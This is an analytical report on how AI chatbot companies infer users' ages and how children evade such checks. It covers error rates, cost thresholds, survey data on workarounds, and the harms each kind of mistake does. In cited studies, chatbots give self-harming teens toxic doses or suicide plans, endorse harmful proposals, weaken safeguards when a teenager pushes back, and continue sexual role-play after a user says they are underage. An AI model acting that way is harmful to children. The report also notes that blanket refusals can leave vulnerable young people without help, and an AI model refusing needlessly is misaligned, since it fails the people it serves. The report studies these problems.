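| Parental controls | High if enabled | Low | Medium |

The low rating for facial estimation rests partly on NIST results from 2024, in which the best algorithms' estimates for teenagers were off by about three to five years on average. The best results from 2025 are clearly better. The low rating still fits a check that must separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds without a buffer, because even Idemia's and Regula's algorithms need a pass mark of 22 to keep the share of 17-year-olds who pass below 10%. The rating seems too harsh for a first check that has a seven-year buffer and is backed by a good second method.

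The side effects of external age checks include loss of privacy, exclusion and bias. According to Lueks and colleagues, the Australian government's trial of age assurance took the view that facial estimation protects privacy well. They disagree, arguing that a face is sensitive data that the firm running the check would not normally have.

Their "high" rating for public acceptance of document checks needs qualifying, because people tend to support such checks in principle but dislike taking part in them. In a 2025 British poll, large majorities favoured age checks, but only 37% would show proof of age to use social media and 19% to use a dating app. In a 2023 American survey, two-thirds were uncomfortable uploading an identity document to a social media company.

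The evidence on how people feel about face scans is less clear. Lueks and colleagues report a 2024 Australian study in which about 38% of adults were comfortable sharing a face scan or voice print, and two-thirds were comfortable showing an identity card. They also write that people in the same study preferred facial age estimation to handing over a document. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless respondents saw showing a card as different from giving a company a copy of it. In every age group, people were most comfortable with a token that confirms their age and reveals nothing else.

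## Which age checks do chatbot companies run now?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Character.AI infer which users may be minors from information they already hold, rather than requiring a document check or face scan from everyone. They restrict or close accounts they suspect belong to minors, and offer an external age check to anyone who objects. The companies use different evidence and treat suspected minors differently. Their own descriptions of these systems contain no error rates.

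### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would estimate its users' ages. It conceded that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT will guess if you’re a teen*. It promised to use the safer version of ChatGPT when it was unsure of a user's age. The system went live on consumer plans on 20 January 2026. OpenAI said it would use the rollout to learn which signals improve accuracy, so it was still adjusting the system while using it to choose which version of ChatGPT people received.

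OpenAI had promised to extend age prediction to the European Union within weeks. In August, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* reported that OpenAI's help page still included that promise. By late November, OpenAI had removed it. The page now describes how verification works in Italy but does not specify whether age prediction covers the whole EU.

That help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, lists these signals: the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The January announcement also listed the user's stated age. OpenAI does not disclose how it weighs these signals, where it sets the threshold, or how much of a conversation the system reads to identify the topics.

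The system can place a user in the teen version even if the date of birth they entered at sign-up makes them 25. Because its predictions change over time, this can happen after months of adult use. The user then receives an email and a prompt to verify their age, and the account stays active in the meantime.

To get the adult version back, the user opens the account settings and completes an age check run by Persona, an outside firm. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government identity document, or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but does not receive them.

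OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. This prevents the classifier from mistaking a verified adult for a minor again, but it also means the classifier can't detect a child who later starts using the account.

### What changes for a suspected minor

Since 18 August 2026, ChatGPT has had a version called ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get this version by default if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. It uses the same chatbot with different settings, instructions and classifiers.

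The teen version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. The chatbot is also meant to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings. OpenAI's head of youth and families said that "the model shouldn't call itself a friend" (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). The teen version shows no advertising, reminds users more often to take a break, and prompts them to work through homework step by step. Parents who link their account can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

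*ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the American children's advocacy organisation Common Sense Media, compared teenagers' accounts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play in both periods. On 201 mental-health prompts that psychiatrists had judged to call for a crisis resource, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share encouraging the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused these changes.

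The testers detected no difference between accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, so 18 appears to be the only age boundary that affects ChatGPT's answers.

### What is known about ChatGPT's errors

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* (March 2026). This is the only reported error rate, and Sherwood News took the same figure from the same Journal report. ChatGPT reportedly had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the rate held for all of them, the system would classify about 12 million minors as adults.

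The 12% figure is hard to interpret without the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors at the same threshold. It is also unclear how OpenAI determined users' true ages, or whether the figure includes teenagers who were easy to classify because they gave their real age at sign-up.

Common Sense Media tested the harder case, a child who claims to be an adult. Its testers registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. None of the accounts moved to the teen version. The testers then told ChatGPT outright that they were 13. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that ChatGPT acknowledged this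 and began a sentence in one answer with "At 13". The accounts still stayed in the adult version, and ChatGPT never asked for proof of age.

If the system missed 12% of such users and the accounts were independent, the chance of missing three out of three would be 0.12³, or about 0.2%. The reported rate therefore probably doesn't apply to accounts like these, though three accounts are too few to estimate the rate that does. The accounts had only a week of this kind of activity, and adults imitating children may not use an account as children do.

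Even so, the result seems inconsistent with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version when its information is incomplete. The user's age was in the conversation, and the language model used it in its answers, but the part of the same product that controls the protections did not act on it.

ChatGPT also mistakes some adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults, including paying subscribers, whom it had put in the teen version. Several objected to sending a selfie, and one threatened to cancel instead. The complaints show that these errors happen, but not how often. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even an error rate of one adult in a thousand would give close to a million people reason to complain.

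### Meta, Character.AI and Google

Meta has more information about a user's age than a chatbot company usually does, because its users also have social media profiles. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), published in May, describes software that searches posts, comments, captions and bios on Instagram and Facebook for clues such as birthday celebrations or school grades. In some countries, the software also examines photos and videos. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) reported that the visual clues include height and bone structure. Meta added a correction in July saying that the system does not use biometric data or identify the person in a picture.

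If Meta suspects that a user is under 13, it deactivates the account and deletes it unless the user proves their age. It moves suspected teenagers to Teen Accounts, which limit what they see and who can contact them. Meta says it has moved millions of accounts this way, but it does not say how many belonged to teenagers. Users who try to change their listed age from under 18 to over 18 must show an identity document or pass a facial age estimate by Yoti.

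These estimates also affect who can use Meta's chatbots. In January 2026 the company announced that it would stop teenagers from talking to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause was worldwide and had no end date. According to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*, the pause also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers based on its age prediction. Teenagers kept access to the general assistant, Meta AI.

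Character.AI went further in October 2025, when it limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day and announced a complete ban from 25 November. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the ban as in force from that date. To find minors, the company built a model that uses a person's choice of characters and other data from the site or third parties, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. Users it flagged went straight to the restricted version. PiunikaWeb reported that adults could appeal to Persona with a selfie, and had to show an identity document only if the selfie was inconclusive.

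Google began using AI in 2025 to distinguish adults from minors on YouTube by their watch histories, according to Fortune (2026). The article does not cover Gemini, Google's chatbot, or how Google treats Gemini users it suspects are minors.

### Claude and its several checks

Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, so it has no teen version. Users must affirm at sign-up that they are 18 or over. Anthropic said in December 2025 that classifiers flag users who mention in chat that they are under 18, and that it disables accounts after a review confirms the user is a minor. It was also developing a classifier to detect less obvious signs that a user is underage. Writing "I'm 13" should therefore trigger a review on Claude, whereas it had no visible effect on the ChatGPT accounts in Common Sense Media's test. That test covered only ChatGPT, so it is unknown whether Claude does better in practice.

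A user whose account Anthropic has disabled can appeal through Yoti with a selfie, a photo of an identity document or an existing Yoti digital ID. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail.

Anthropic also uses age signals from app stores. In certain US states, app stores must check users' ages and pass the result to app developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the Claude mobile app blocks anyone the store identifies as under 18. Anthropic cannot correct a wrong age, so an adult who is blocked by mistake has to ask Apple or Google to fix it.

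Anthropic introduced a separate identity check with Persona in April 2026. Gizmodo reported that it asks some users for a government document and a live selfie. The check's purpose is broader than age, but Anthropic says it may ban an account after the check for reasons that include use by someone under 18.

### Account data, conversations or activations?

| Service | Evidence for the inference | What happens to a suspected minor | How an adult can object |
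|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Account age, hours, usage, stated age, general topics | Moves to ChatGPT for Teens | Persona: selfie, document or both |
| Instagram and Facebook | Profiles, posts, photos, activity | Under 13: loses the account; 13 to 17: moves to a Teen Account | Proof of age; document or Yoti face estimate to change a birthday |
| Character.AI | Choice of characters, other site and third-party data | Loses open-ended chat | Persona: selfie, then document if needed |
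| Claude | Statements and other signs in conversations | Loses the account | Yoti: selfie, document or digital ID |

ChatGPT, Character.AI and Meta use account-level age prediction, although Meta's evidence comes mostly from social media and its May announcement does not mention chats with Meta AI. Anthropic is the only one of the four that describes inferring age from conversations as its main method. ChatGPT does this in part, because its classifier considers general topics, which it can only get from conversations.

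OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic do not mention using activation probes to estimate age in their descriptions of these checks, and neither do the press accounts of Character.AI and YouTube. A company could use a probe without announcing it, and OpenAI describes its signals only in general terms. But as far as the public record shows, the internal age estimates discussed earlier remain a research method.

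### Whom the external check never reaches

The two-stage pattern is attractive because the first stage costs little per user and requires no action from most adults. The external check is slower and more intrusive, so companies keep it for disputed cases. It can restore access for an adult mistaken for a child, but it cannot find a child mistaken for an adult, because that child has no reason to object.

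The check can even add to the number of missed children. Let m be the share of minors whom the inference misses, a the share of flagged minors who try the external check, and f the share of those who wrongly pass. The total share treated as adults is then

m + (1 − m) × a × f

If m is the reported 12%, half of the flagged minors try a face scan, and 5% of those who try it pass, the total rises from 12% to 14.2%. Even a face scan that no minor could pass would leave the total at 12%.

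How many flagged users take the age check depends on what they lose by skipping it. A flagged ChatGPT user can keep using the teen version indefinitely, so some misflagged adults will probably never appeal. A flagged Claude user has to pass a check or stop using the account. Neither company checks users it has not flagged. OpenAI does not show the option to verify in the settings of accounts it already identifies as adult.

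There are exceptions. OpenAI mentions separate notices that require some users to verify their age by a deadline, and Meta checks people who try to change their birthday to make themselves older. App-store signals are the biggest exception, because they can identify a child before the first message, however adult the child's writing seems. Anthropic uses them only in its mobile app and only in certain US states, so detecting a child who opens Claude in a browser still depends on the classifier.

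## What do mistakes cost children and adults?

No chatbot company publishes both the share of children its system misses and the share of adults it wrongly flags as children. Both rates are available for Zhang and colleagues' system, which was tested on invented Chinese dialogues. It recognised 90.4% of the minors, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 6.2% of the adults. On a service where most users are adults, even that small rate would misclassify a large number of them.

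### One million users

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, 10% of them minors, and its system makes errors at these rates. It correctly flags 90,400 of the 100,000 minors and misses 9,600. It also wrongly flags about 55,700 of the 900,000 adults. Only 62% of flagged users are therefore minors, compared with 94% in the test, which had equal numbers of adults and minors.

| Share of users who are minors | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults misflagged | Minors among flagged users |
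|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,400 | 9,600 | 55,700 | 62% |
| 5% | 45,200 | 4,800 | 58,800 | 43% |

With 5% minors, most of the flagged users are adults, although the system is exactly as good as before. If π is the share of minors, r the recall and f the share of adults misflagged, the share of flagged users who are minors is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If 10% of users are minors, f would have to fall from 6.2% to about 1.1% before nine in ten flagged users were minors. A 10% share is realistic for a general assistant, since The Decoder reports that about a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users are under 18.

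The counts are illustrative because the dialogues were synthetic. Zhang and colleagues made their adults resemble teenagers, which probably raised the share wrongly flagged, while their minors gave more hints about their age than a child asking a maths question would. The rates also apply to single conversations. If errors were independent, a company that checked ten conversations per adult and acted on any positive result would flag 47% of adults. Real errors would probably cluster on certain people, making the share lower, but a system that checks repeatedly still needs a much lower error rate than one that checks once.

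### A threshold from the two costs

Whether 55,700 misflagged adults are too many depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, C_child the cost of wrongly treating a child as an adult, and C_adult the cost of wrongly treating an adult as a child. The company has two options:

- **Treat the user as a child.** This is a mistake only if the user is an adult, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_adult.
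- **Treat the user as an adult.** This is a mistake only if the user is a child, so the expected cost is p × C_child.

The first option is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_adult is less than p × C_child, which rearranges to

p > C_adult / (C_adult + C_child)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same rule for classifiers in general and credits it to Elkan. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If treating a child as an adult is ten times as bad as treating an adult as a child, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. With this threshold, a user with a 15% chance of being a minor is probably an adult but should still get the child's version.

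The harm from mistakes varies by feature, so the thresholds should too. This table uses invented ratios to show how far apart the thresholds can be.

| Measure | Cost of a missed child (misflagged adult = 1) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off romantic role-play | 20 | 5% |
| Giving homework hints instead of answers | 1 | 50% |
| Closing the account | 0.25 | 80% |

The last ratio is low because closing the account adds little for a child already protected by the other rules, while an adult loses everything stored there. OpenAI instead moves a suspected minor to the whole teen version of ChatGPT at once, so the same threshold applies to both homework reminders and sexual role-play.

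Ma and colleagues point out that an age check for the same claim, "over eighteen", may decide whether someone can see a website or buy a regulated product, and that a mistake has very different consequences in the two cases. They suggest that a service start with the decision, then work out what it needs to know about the user's age, and choose the technology last.

In *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI promises to choose the under-18 version when in doubt. This implies a threshold below 50% for treating a user as a minor, but the company has not said how far below. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* that companies should have to show that they err on the side of caution with minors, and that OpenAI's system needs rigorous testing and audits. An auditor would need to know how often the system mistakes children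 for adults and adults for children at the same threshold, and the relative weight the company gave these errors when it chose that threshold.

### When a score is not a probability

The rule works only if p is a real probability, meaning that about 9 in every 100 users with a score of 0.09 are minors. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), who discuss this problem for medical tests in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that a score can support good decisions even if it is accurate only around the threshold in use. But developers often train classifiers on balanced data, which makes the scores too high for a population in which the condition is rare.

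The same happens with age. Suppose a company trains a classifier on equal numbers of minors and adults, then uses it where 10% of users are minors. To correct a score, the company converts it to odds and multiplies them by the odds that a user of the service is a minor, here 1 to 9. A true probability of 9% then corresponds to a score of 0.47. If only 5% of users were minors, it would correspond to a score of 0.66. A company that set the threshold at a score of 0.09 would flag far too many adults.

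If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the score would have to exceed 0.90, which matches the rule in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of such corrections. The correction assumes that minors and adults each write the same way on the service as in the training data. This assumption is doubtful when a language model wrote the training data.

### What a missed child faces

C_child is the extra harm that a child suffers in the adult version compared with the child's version, so it is smaller than the total harm that chatbots do to children. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this extra harm. The researchers simulated 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17, with and without an instruction telling the chatbot about its teenage user, and scored them on 22 safety criteria.

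The instruction reduced failures but did not end them. Without it, chatbots became less safe when the teenager pushed back on an answer. Failures over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and more than 80% of the chatbots showed this pattern. A teenager who is not identified as a minor is therefore at greater risk if they argue with the chatbot than if they accept its first answer.

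The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 47.1% reported at least one harm from a chatbot. In the survey, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged them to think about suicide. Younger adolescents reported this more often. The figures do not separate chatbots that treated the teenagers as adults from those that had their correct age.

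In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, researchers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that 44% of the answers contained harmful content, including toxic doses of common medicines and a step-by-step suicide plan. It also found that newer models respond much better when a young user states a wish to die outright, but they handle indirect language less well. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, three of ten therapy and companion bots supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". The ten bots endorsed almost a third of the harmful proposals put to them, and the two companion bots among them endorsed 58%.

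Some of this harm would remain even if the company knew every user's age. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a role-play in which a user told the chatbot they were underage and it continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact. In the cost rule, C_child is close to zero if the child's version is no safer than the adult one.

C_child also rises when a company adds adult material, even if its age classifier is no less accurate. OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" with erotic text chats, which its own wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed, The Decoder reported. The 12% of minors whom its age prediction reportedly misclassified as adults would have gained access to erotica as well as losing the teen protections. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in March 2026, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical difficulties.

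The worst possible harm is a death, as the lawsuits allege. Such cases are rare and courts have not settled what caused them, so nobody can calculate C_child from data alone. Someone has to judge how to weigh a small chance of a death against annoying many adults. If a company published its threshold, others could at least see that judgement.

### What teenagers lose when the system is right

Restrictions can also harm the teenagers they are meant to protect. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as relevant to teenagers, most of them about companion chatbots. Some writers objected that age limits had taken away comfort and creative play along with the sexual content. One had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Others had used chatbots to try out pronouns, or to practise romantic conversations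 before finding the confidence to tell a crush they liked him.

One of these writers recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material, and others stressed the need for time to adjust and for alternatives. These views favour narrow restrictions over a complete ban such as Character.AI's, especially for heavy users. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) mentions reports of teenagers spending up to seven hours a day on that site.

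The same posts also contain reasons to restrict access. Writers described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and one had a panic attack when they found the site unavailable. An abrupt ban would be hardest on such users, who may also benefit most from stopping. *What Parents Can See* (2026) found a similar mixture of benefits and harms in other Reddit communities. One user credited a chatbot with greatly improving their depression, while a parent found messages encouraging suicide in their daughter's chat history. Neither study can measure how common these experiences are, because people choose what to post and the researchers did not verify anyone's age.

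The cost rule can account for this loss because Flores and colleagues state it in terms of all four outcomes, including the two correct decisions. Each cost is therefore the difference between the wrong treatment and the right one. Suppose a misflagged adult has a cost of 1 and a missed child a cost of 10, but correctly restricting a child still has a cost of 4. C_child is then 6 instead of 10, and the threshold rises from 9% to 14%. If a ban harmed a child more than the unrestricted chatbot would, even a certain age estimate could not justify the ban.

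Refusing to answer can cause such harm. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child-safety experts who reviewed chatbots' answers to young people warned that a refusal can leave a vulnerable young person with no response. Most of the experts also pointed to answers that missed the context and gave dangerous information, such as telling a would-be runaway to find somewhere with housing, food and support. One expert asked where a very young student would go on that advice.

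Sexual content raises the same difficulty. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, which recorded what young people typed, found that sexual and romantic role-play were among the most common uses, but some of the other sexual content was questions about sexual health. A filter that blocks all sexual content would also block information that a teenager may be too embarrassed to ask an adult for.

### What a misflagged adult loses

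Most adults given ChatGPT's teen version by mistake lose little. TechRadar gives the example of an adult who asks for a wine pairing and is told they are too young to drink. A novelist loses more, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the teen rules would restrict discussion of suicide and self-harm "even in a creative writing setting", according to Biometric Update's *Chat, am I old enough to flirt with you*.

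Altman also said that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities if harm was imminent. If an adult in the teen version confided such thoughts, OpenAI might call the police, which it would not have done if it had recognised the user as an adult. The call might help or harm, depending on the person, but the adult would not have agreed to it.

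For some people, being asked for a selfie or an identity document is the main harm. One writer in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection gave up a companion app after it restricted the account and asked for a face check, because they feared being hacked or identified. In the example with 10% minors, about 55,700 adults would have to choose between sharing a selfie or document and accepting the child's version.

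Closing an account does much more harm. In the forum thread *Help with age verification*, Seamus (2026), a user with low vision, describes losing access to Claude in May 2026 after being told by email that the account showed signs of use by a child. The face check repeatedly failed to determine an age, and Seamus had no identity document yet. The appeal link would expire after 28 days, and the account held all of Seamus's chats and the chatbot's memory. Seamus had regained access by November, after obtaining a state ID, photographing it with difficulty and scanning a code with a second device.

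Seamus does not give an age and may have been a minor in May, so the case does not prove that Anthropic made a mistake. It does show how a mistake would affect an adult with the same disability and no document. Nobody knows how many people are in that position. Ma and colleagues reviewed 85 publications, none of which studied people refused by an age check, and the literature rarely identifies who owes a wrongly excluded user an explanation or a remedy.

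### Mistakes that last one answer and mistakes that last months

A mistaken graded adaptation, such as an explanation that is too simple, does little harm because the user can correct it. If an adult asks how compound interest works and the chatbot explains it with pocket money, the adult can reply, "I'm an accountant, give me the formula", and can get the right answer after one extra message. A user who is wrongly refused access cannot correct the chatbot this way, because the conversation is closed to them.

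The harm from a mistake therefore depends on how long it lasts and who has to repair it. ChatGPT's teen version is an intermediate case because OpenAI keeps the account active, so an adult placed in it by mistake can still use most features while deciding whether to verify. Anthropic disables the account first and reinstates it after a successful check. If both companies had equally good classifiers, the cost rule would require Anthropic to be much surer before acting. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that their own system's output should not trigger high-stakes automatic actions by itself, and they want human review and a way to appeal for uncertain cases.

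Graded adaptation has two weaknesses. Users who receive a shorter or blander answer may never learn that the chatbot left something out, so they can't correct it. A correction in the next turn also comes too late if the chatbot has already told a child it mistook for an adult what dose is toxic. Graded adaptation suits tone and difficulty, where mistaking a child for an adult, or an adult for a child, does little harm. Information that could kill a child needs a firm rule that applies even when the estimated chance that the user is a child is low, or a rule that applies to every user.

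### Child-safe settings for everyone

A company can avoid estimating age by giving all users the child's version. It would then miss no children and would not have to ask anyone for a selfie, but the restrictions would apply to every adult. Some laws allow this instead of an age check.

The million-user example shows when it would be worthwhile. Count each adult under child rules as a cost of 1 and each missed child as a cost of k. With 10% minors, the totals are:

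- **Adult version for everyone:** 100,000k
- **Classifier:** 9,600k + 55,700
- **Child's version for everyone:** 900,000

If missing a child is ten times as bad as restricting an adult, these come to 1,000,000, 151,700 and 900,000, so the classifier does by far the least harm. Giving everyone the child's version does less harm than the classifier only when k, the ratio between the two harms, exceeds about 88. Some people would accept a ratio that high for sexual role-play, given what a child might see, but hardly anyone would for homework hints.

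Some protections have almost no downside for adults. Including a crisis hotline in an answer about suicide helps adults too, and few adults need a chatbot to claim that it has feelings. If C_adult is close to zero, so is the threshold, and under the rule the company should protect everyone without asking their age. A company could even use, for all users, the instruction that Mock and colleagues tested, but it would first have to find out how it affects answers to adults.

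Users clearly lose something when chatbots restrict role-play. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, found that dissatisfaction often followed tighter limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play, especially on the companion services Character.AI and Replika. Some users did not understand what the company had changed or why. The users' ages are unknown, so some complaints may come from the minors whom such limits are meant to protect.

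Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes the opposite default, in which everyone counts as an adult unless their device has a "child flag". Parents would switch the flag on once on each device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to look for it and block that content. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions and bans for minors, arguing that they inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools.

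A flag that parents set on a child's phone would misflag very few adults, but it would miss every child whose parents did not set it. In the American survey mentioned earlier, about 47% of parents fully used the controls on their children's phones. If the same share set the flag, 53,000 of the 100,000 minors would go unprotected, compared with 9,600 under the classifier. The flag would then do less harm overall than the classifier only if missing a child were less than about 1.3 times as bad as misflagging an adult. A flag switched on by default on every phone sold for a child would do better, because children would be protected unless their parents turned it off.

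## How do users get round each method?

The error rates so far come mostly from tests in which nobody was trying to mislead the system. A teenager who wants the adult version of a chatbot may borrow a document, lie about their age or switch to another service. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Britain and Australia. British law has required services with pornography or certain other harmful material to check ages since July 2025, and Australia has required social media companies to keep under-16s from holding accounts since December 2025. Surveys in these countries give no separate figure for chatbots, but they are still a useful guide because chatbot companies use many of the same external checks and serve many of the same people. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) gives the British regulator's latest count of young users.

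### What children say they have done

BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 British children aged 11 to 17 for the government, found that 39% had got round at least one age check. Another 14% had tried and failed. The 39% includes children who ticked a box or typed a false birthday, so it doesn't measure how often stronger checks fail. Only 45% of all the children surveyed had ever encountered a stronger check, such as a face scan or a request for an identity document.

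The charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 British children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Particle.news' *UK Survey Shows Kids Bypassing Age Checks Under Online Safety Act* reports that 32% of the children had bypassed a check. StartupNiti's *UK survey reveals children bypass age checks parents often permit it* lists their methods.

Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reported that platforms in Australia had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. Many children nevertheless kept their accounts. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the restrictions until about three months after they began. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share using such a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9%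 to 81.5%.

The table compares the ways users get round each method. The British columns give shares of all children surveyed. The BMG figure for false birthdays is calculated from BMG's published percentages. The Australian column covers only the 357 children who still had an account, and they could give more than one reason.

| Route | UK, ages 11–17 (BMG) | UK, ages 9–16 (Internet Matters) | Australia, ages 10–15, kept an account |
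|---|---|---|---|
| False age or birthday | about 11% | 13% | 37.1% |
| Someone else's login | not reported | 9% | not reported |
| Someone else's device | not reported | 8% | not reported |
| Someone else's ID | about 4% | 6% | 12.0%, including make-up and similar tricks |
| Connection through another country | 10% | 7% | 7.4% |
| Parent's help | 4% | not reported | 10.9% |

Most of the Australian children who kept an account did not need a workaround. Half (50.2%) said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said a check had got their age wrong. The low figures for borrowed documents and rerouted connections therefore don't show that those methods are difficult. More children may try them once platforms check more accounts.

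All of these figures depend on children admitting what they did. In the BMG survey, most parents answered first and then handed the device to their child. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, told the Science Media Centre that this was like asking drivers about speeding with a policeman beside them. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports an Ofcom survey in which only 5% of children said they had bypassed an age gate, although 16% thought they could. Differences in wording and in what counts as a check probably explain much of the gap between 5% and 39%.

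### Borrowed documents, adult faces and willing parents

Few British children reported using someone else's identity document, but only 17% of those in the BMG survey had encountered a check that required one. About 4% of all the children surveyed had used the details of a relative or another person, which may be a sizeable minority of those who could have tried.

The simplest way to fool a face scan is to show it an image of an adult. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* explains that Ofcom fined the pornography company AVS £1 million over a check that relied on an uploaded photo and was too easy for children to get round. Liveness detection is meant to catch such images. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that some services had left it out or had set no buffer above the legal age. In December 2025, around one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating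 services that already had age checks. Dating companies have since begun to add both safeguards.

Liveness detection does not stop a real teenager who looks older. In a June 2026 survey by the data company Pureprofile, 31% of Australian under-16s had been given a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16 (AdNews, *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban*, 2026). Some may have disguised themselves, but others may have been lucky. One parent told eSafety that the software had judged both their children, aged 13 and 15, to be over 16. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that some platforms also let children repeat the same check until they got the result they wanted, so they could get through reliably even if the software made only occasional errors.

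Parents can defeat almost any external check by completing it themselves. Particle.news reported that 26% of parents in the Internet Matters survey had allowed their child to bypass a check, while 4% of children told BMG Research that a parent had helped them. A parent can allow a bypass without helping, and may have good reasons for doing either. A system that relies on parents to supervise also has the problem that some don't know their children use social media. Among Australian children who used it, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the restrictions began.

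### Who was behind the rise in VPN use?

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's connection through a server elsewhere, so a website may treat the user as being in another country. The number of people in Britain using VPN apps each day doubled to around 1.5 million after the July 2025 rules took effect, then fell to 900,000 by November. Many people took the rise as a sign that children were evading the checks.

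The VPN figures come from Apptopia, a firm that tracks app use (TechRadar's *Ofcom weighs "further action" on VPNs following Online Safety Act*). As The Independent pointed out, they don't separate children from adults who wanted to watch pornography without identifying themselves. In a survey of British pornography users described in *Nearly Half of UK Porn Users Bypass Age Checks After New Law*, 29% said they had used a VPN to avoid the checks.

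Surveys of children show no comparable jump in VPN use. Cawthorne (2025), in *New research from Childnet shows that the ‘surge’ in VPN use*, and Freeman-Tayler (2025), in *New data shows no rise in children’s VPN use*, both concluded that children did not cause the spike. In the later BMG survey, 29% of the children who had used a VPN started in the six-month period that included July 2025 and 25% in the six months after it, so there was no obvious rush when the law changed.

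Having a VPN is also poor evidence that a child is evading anything. The most common reason children gave BMG Research for using one was privacy, and 43% of current users said a parent paid for their VPN. Only 7% of all children used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Ofcom reports that 5% of children had used one to reach restricted content or features in the previous six months, but warns that children may under-report this.

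A VPN helps a child get round a chatbot's age check only if the company applies the check in some countries and not others. The VPN doesn't change what the child writes, so age inference that runs everywhere would still use the same text.

### When a child claims to be an adult

A child can get round a text-based age estimate by writing formally, claiming to be an adult, or leaving out school and parents. Formal writing can also produce a wrong estimate when the user isn't trying to deceive, as the case of Lee's 17-year-old showed. A claim to be an adult is harder for a designer to handle because an honest adult would write the same words.

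Suppose a conversation gives a 60% chance that the user is a minor, and the user then writes "I'm 32". If every adult would say something like this after being restricted, and half of the minors would lie, the chance that the user is a minor falls to

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) = 43%

If nine in ten minors would lie about their age, a user's claim to be an adult lowers the estimated probability that they are a minor only to 57%. The claim therefore becomes weaker evidence as more children learn that it works. Ignoring such claims frustrates truthful adults, but believing them makes the check as easy to evade as a date-of-birth form. A sensible company would accept a claim for small matters, such as the tone of an explanation, and ask for outside evidence before unlocking anything dangerous.

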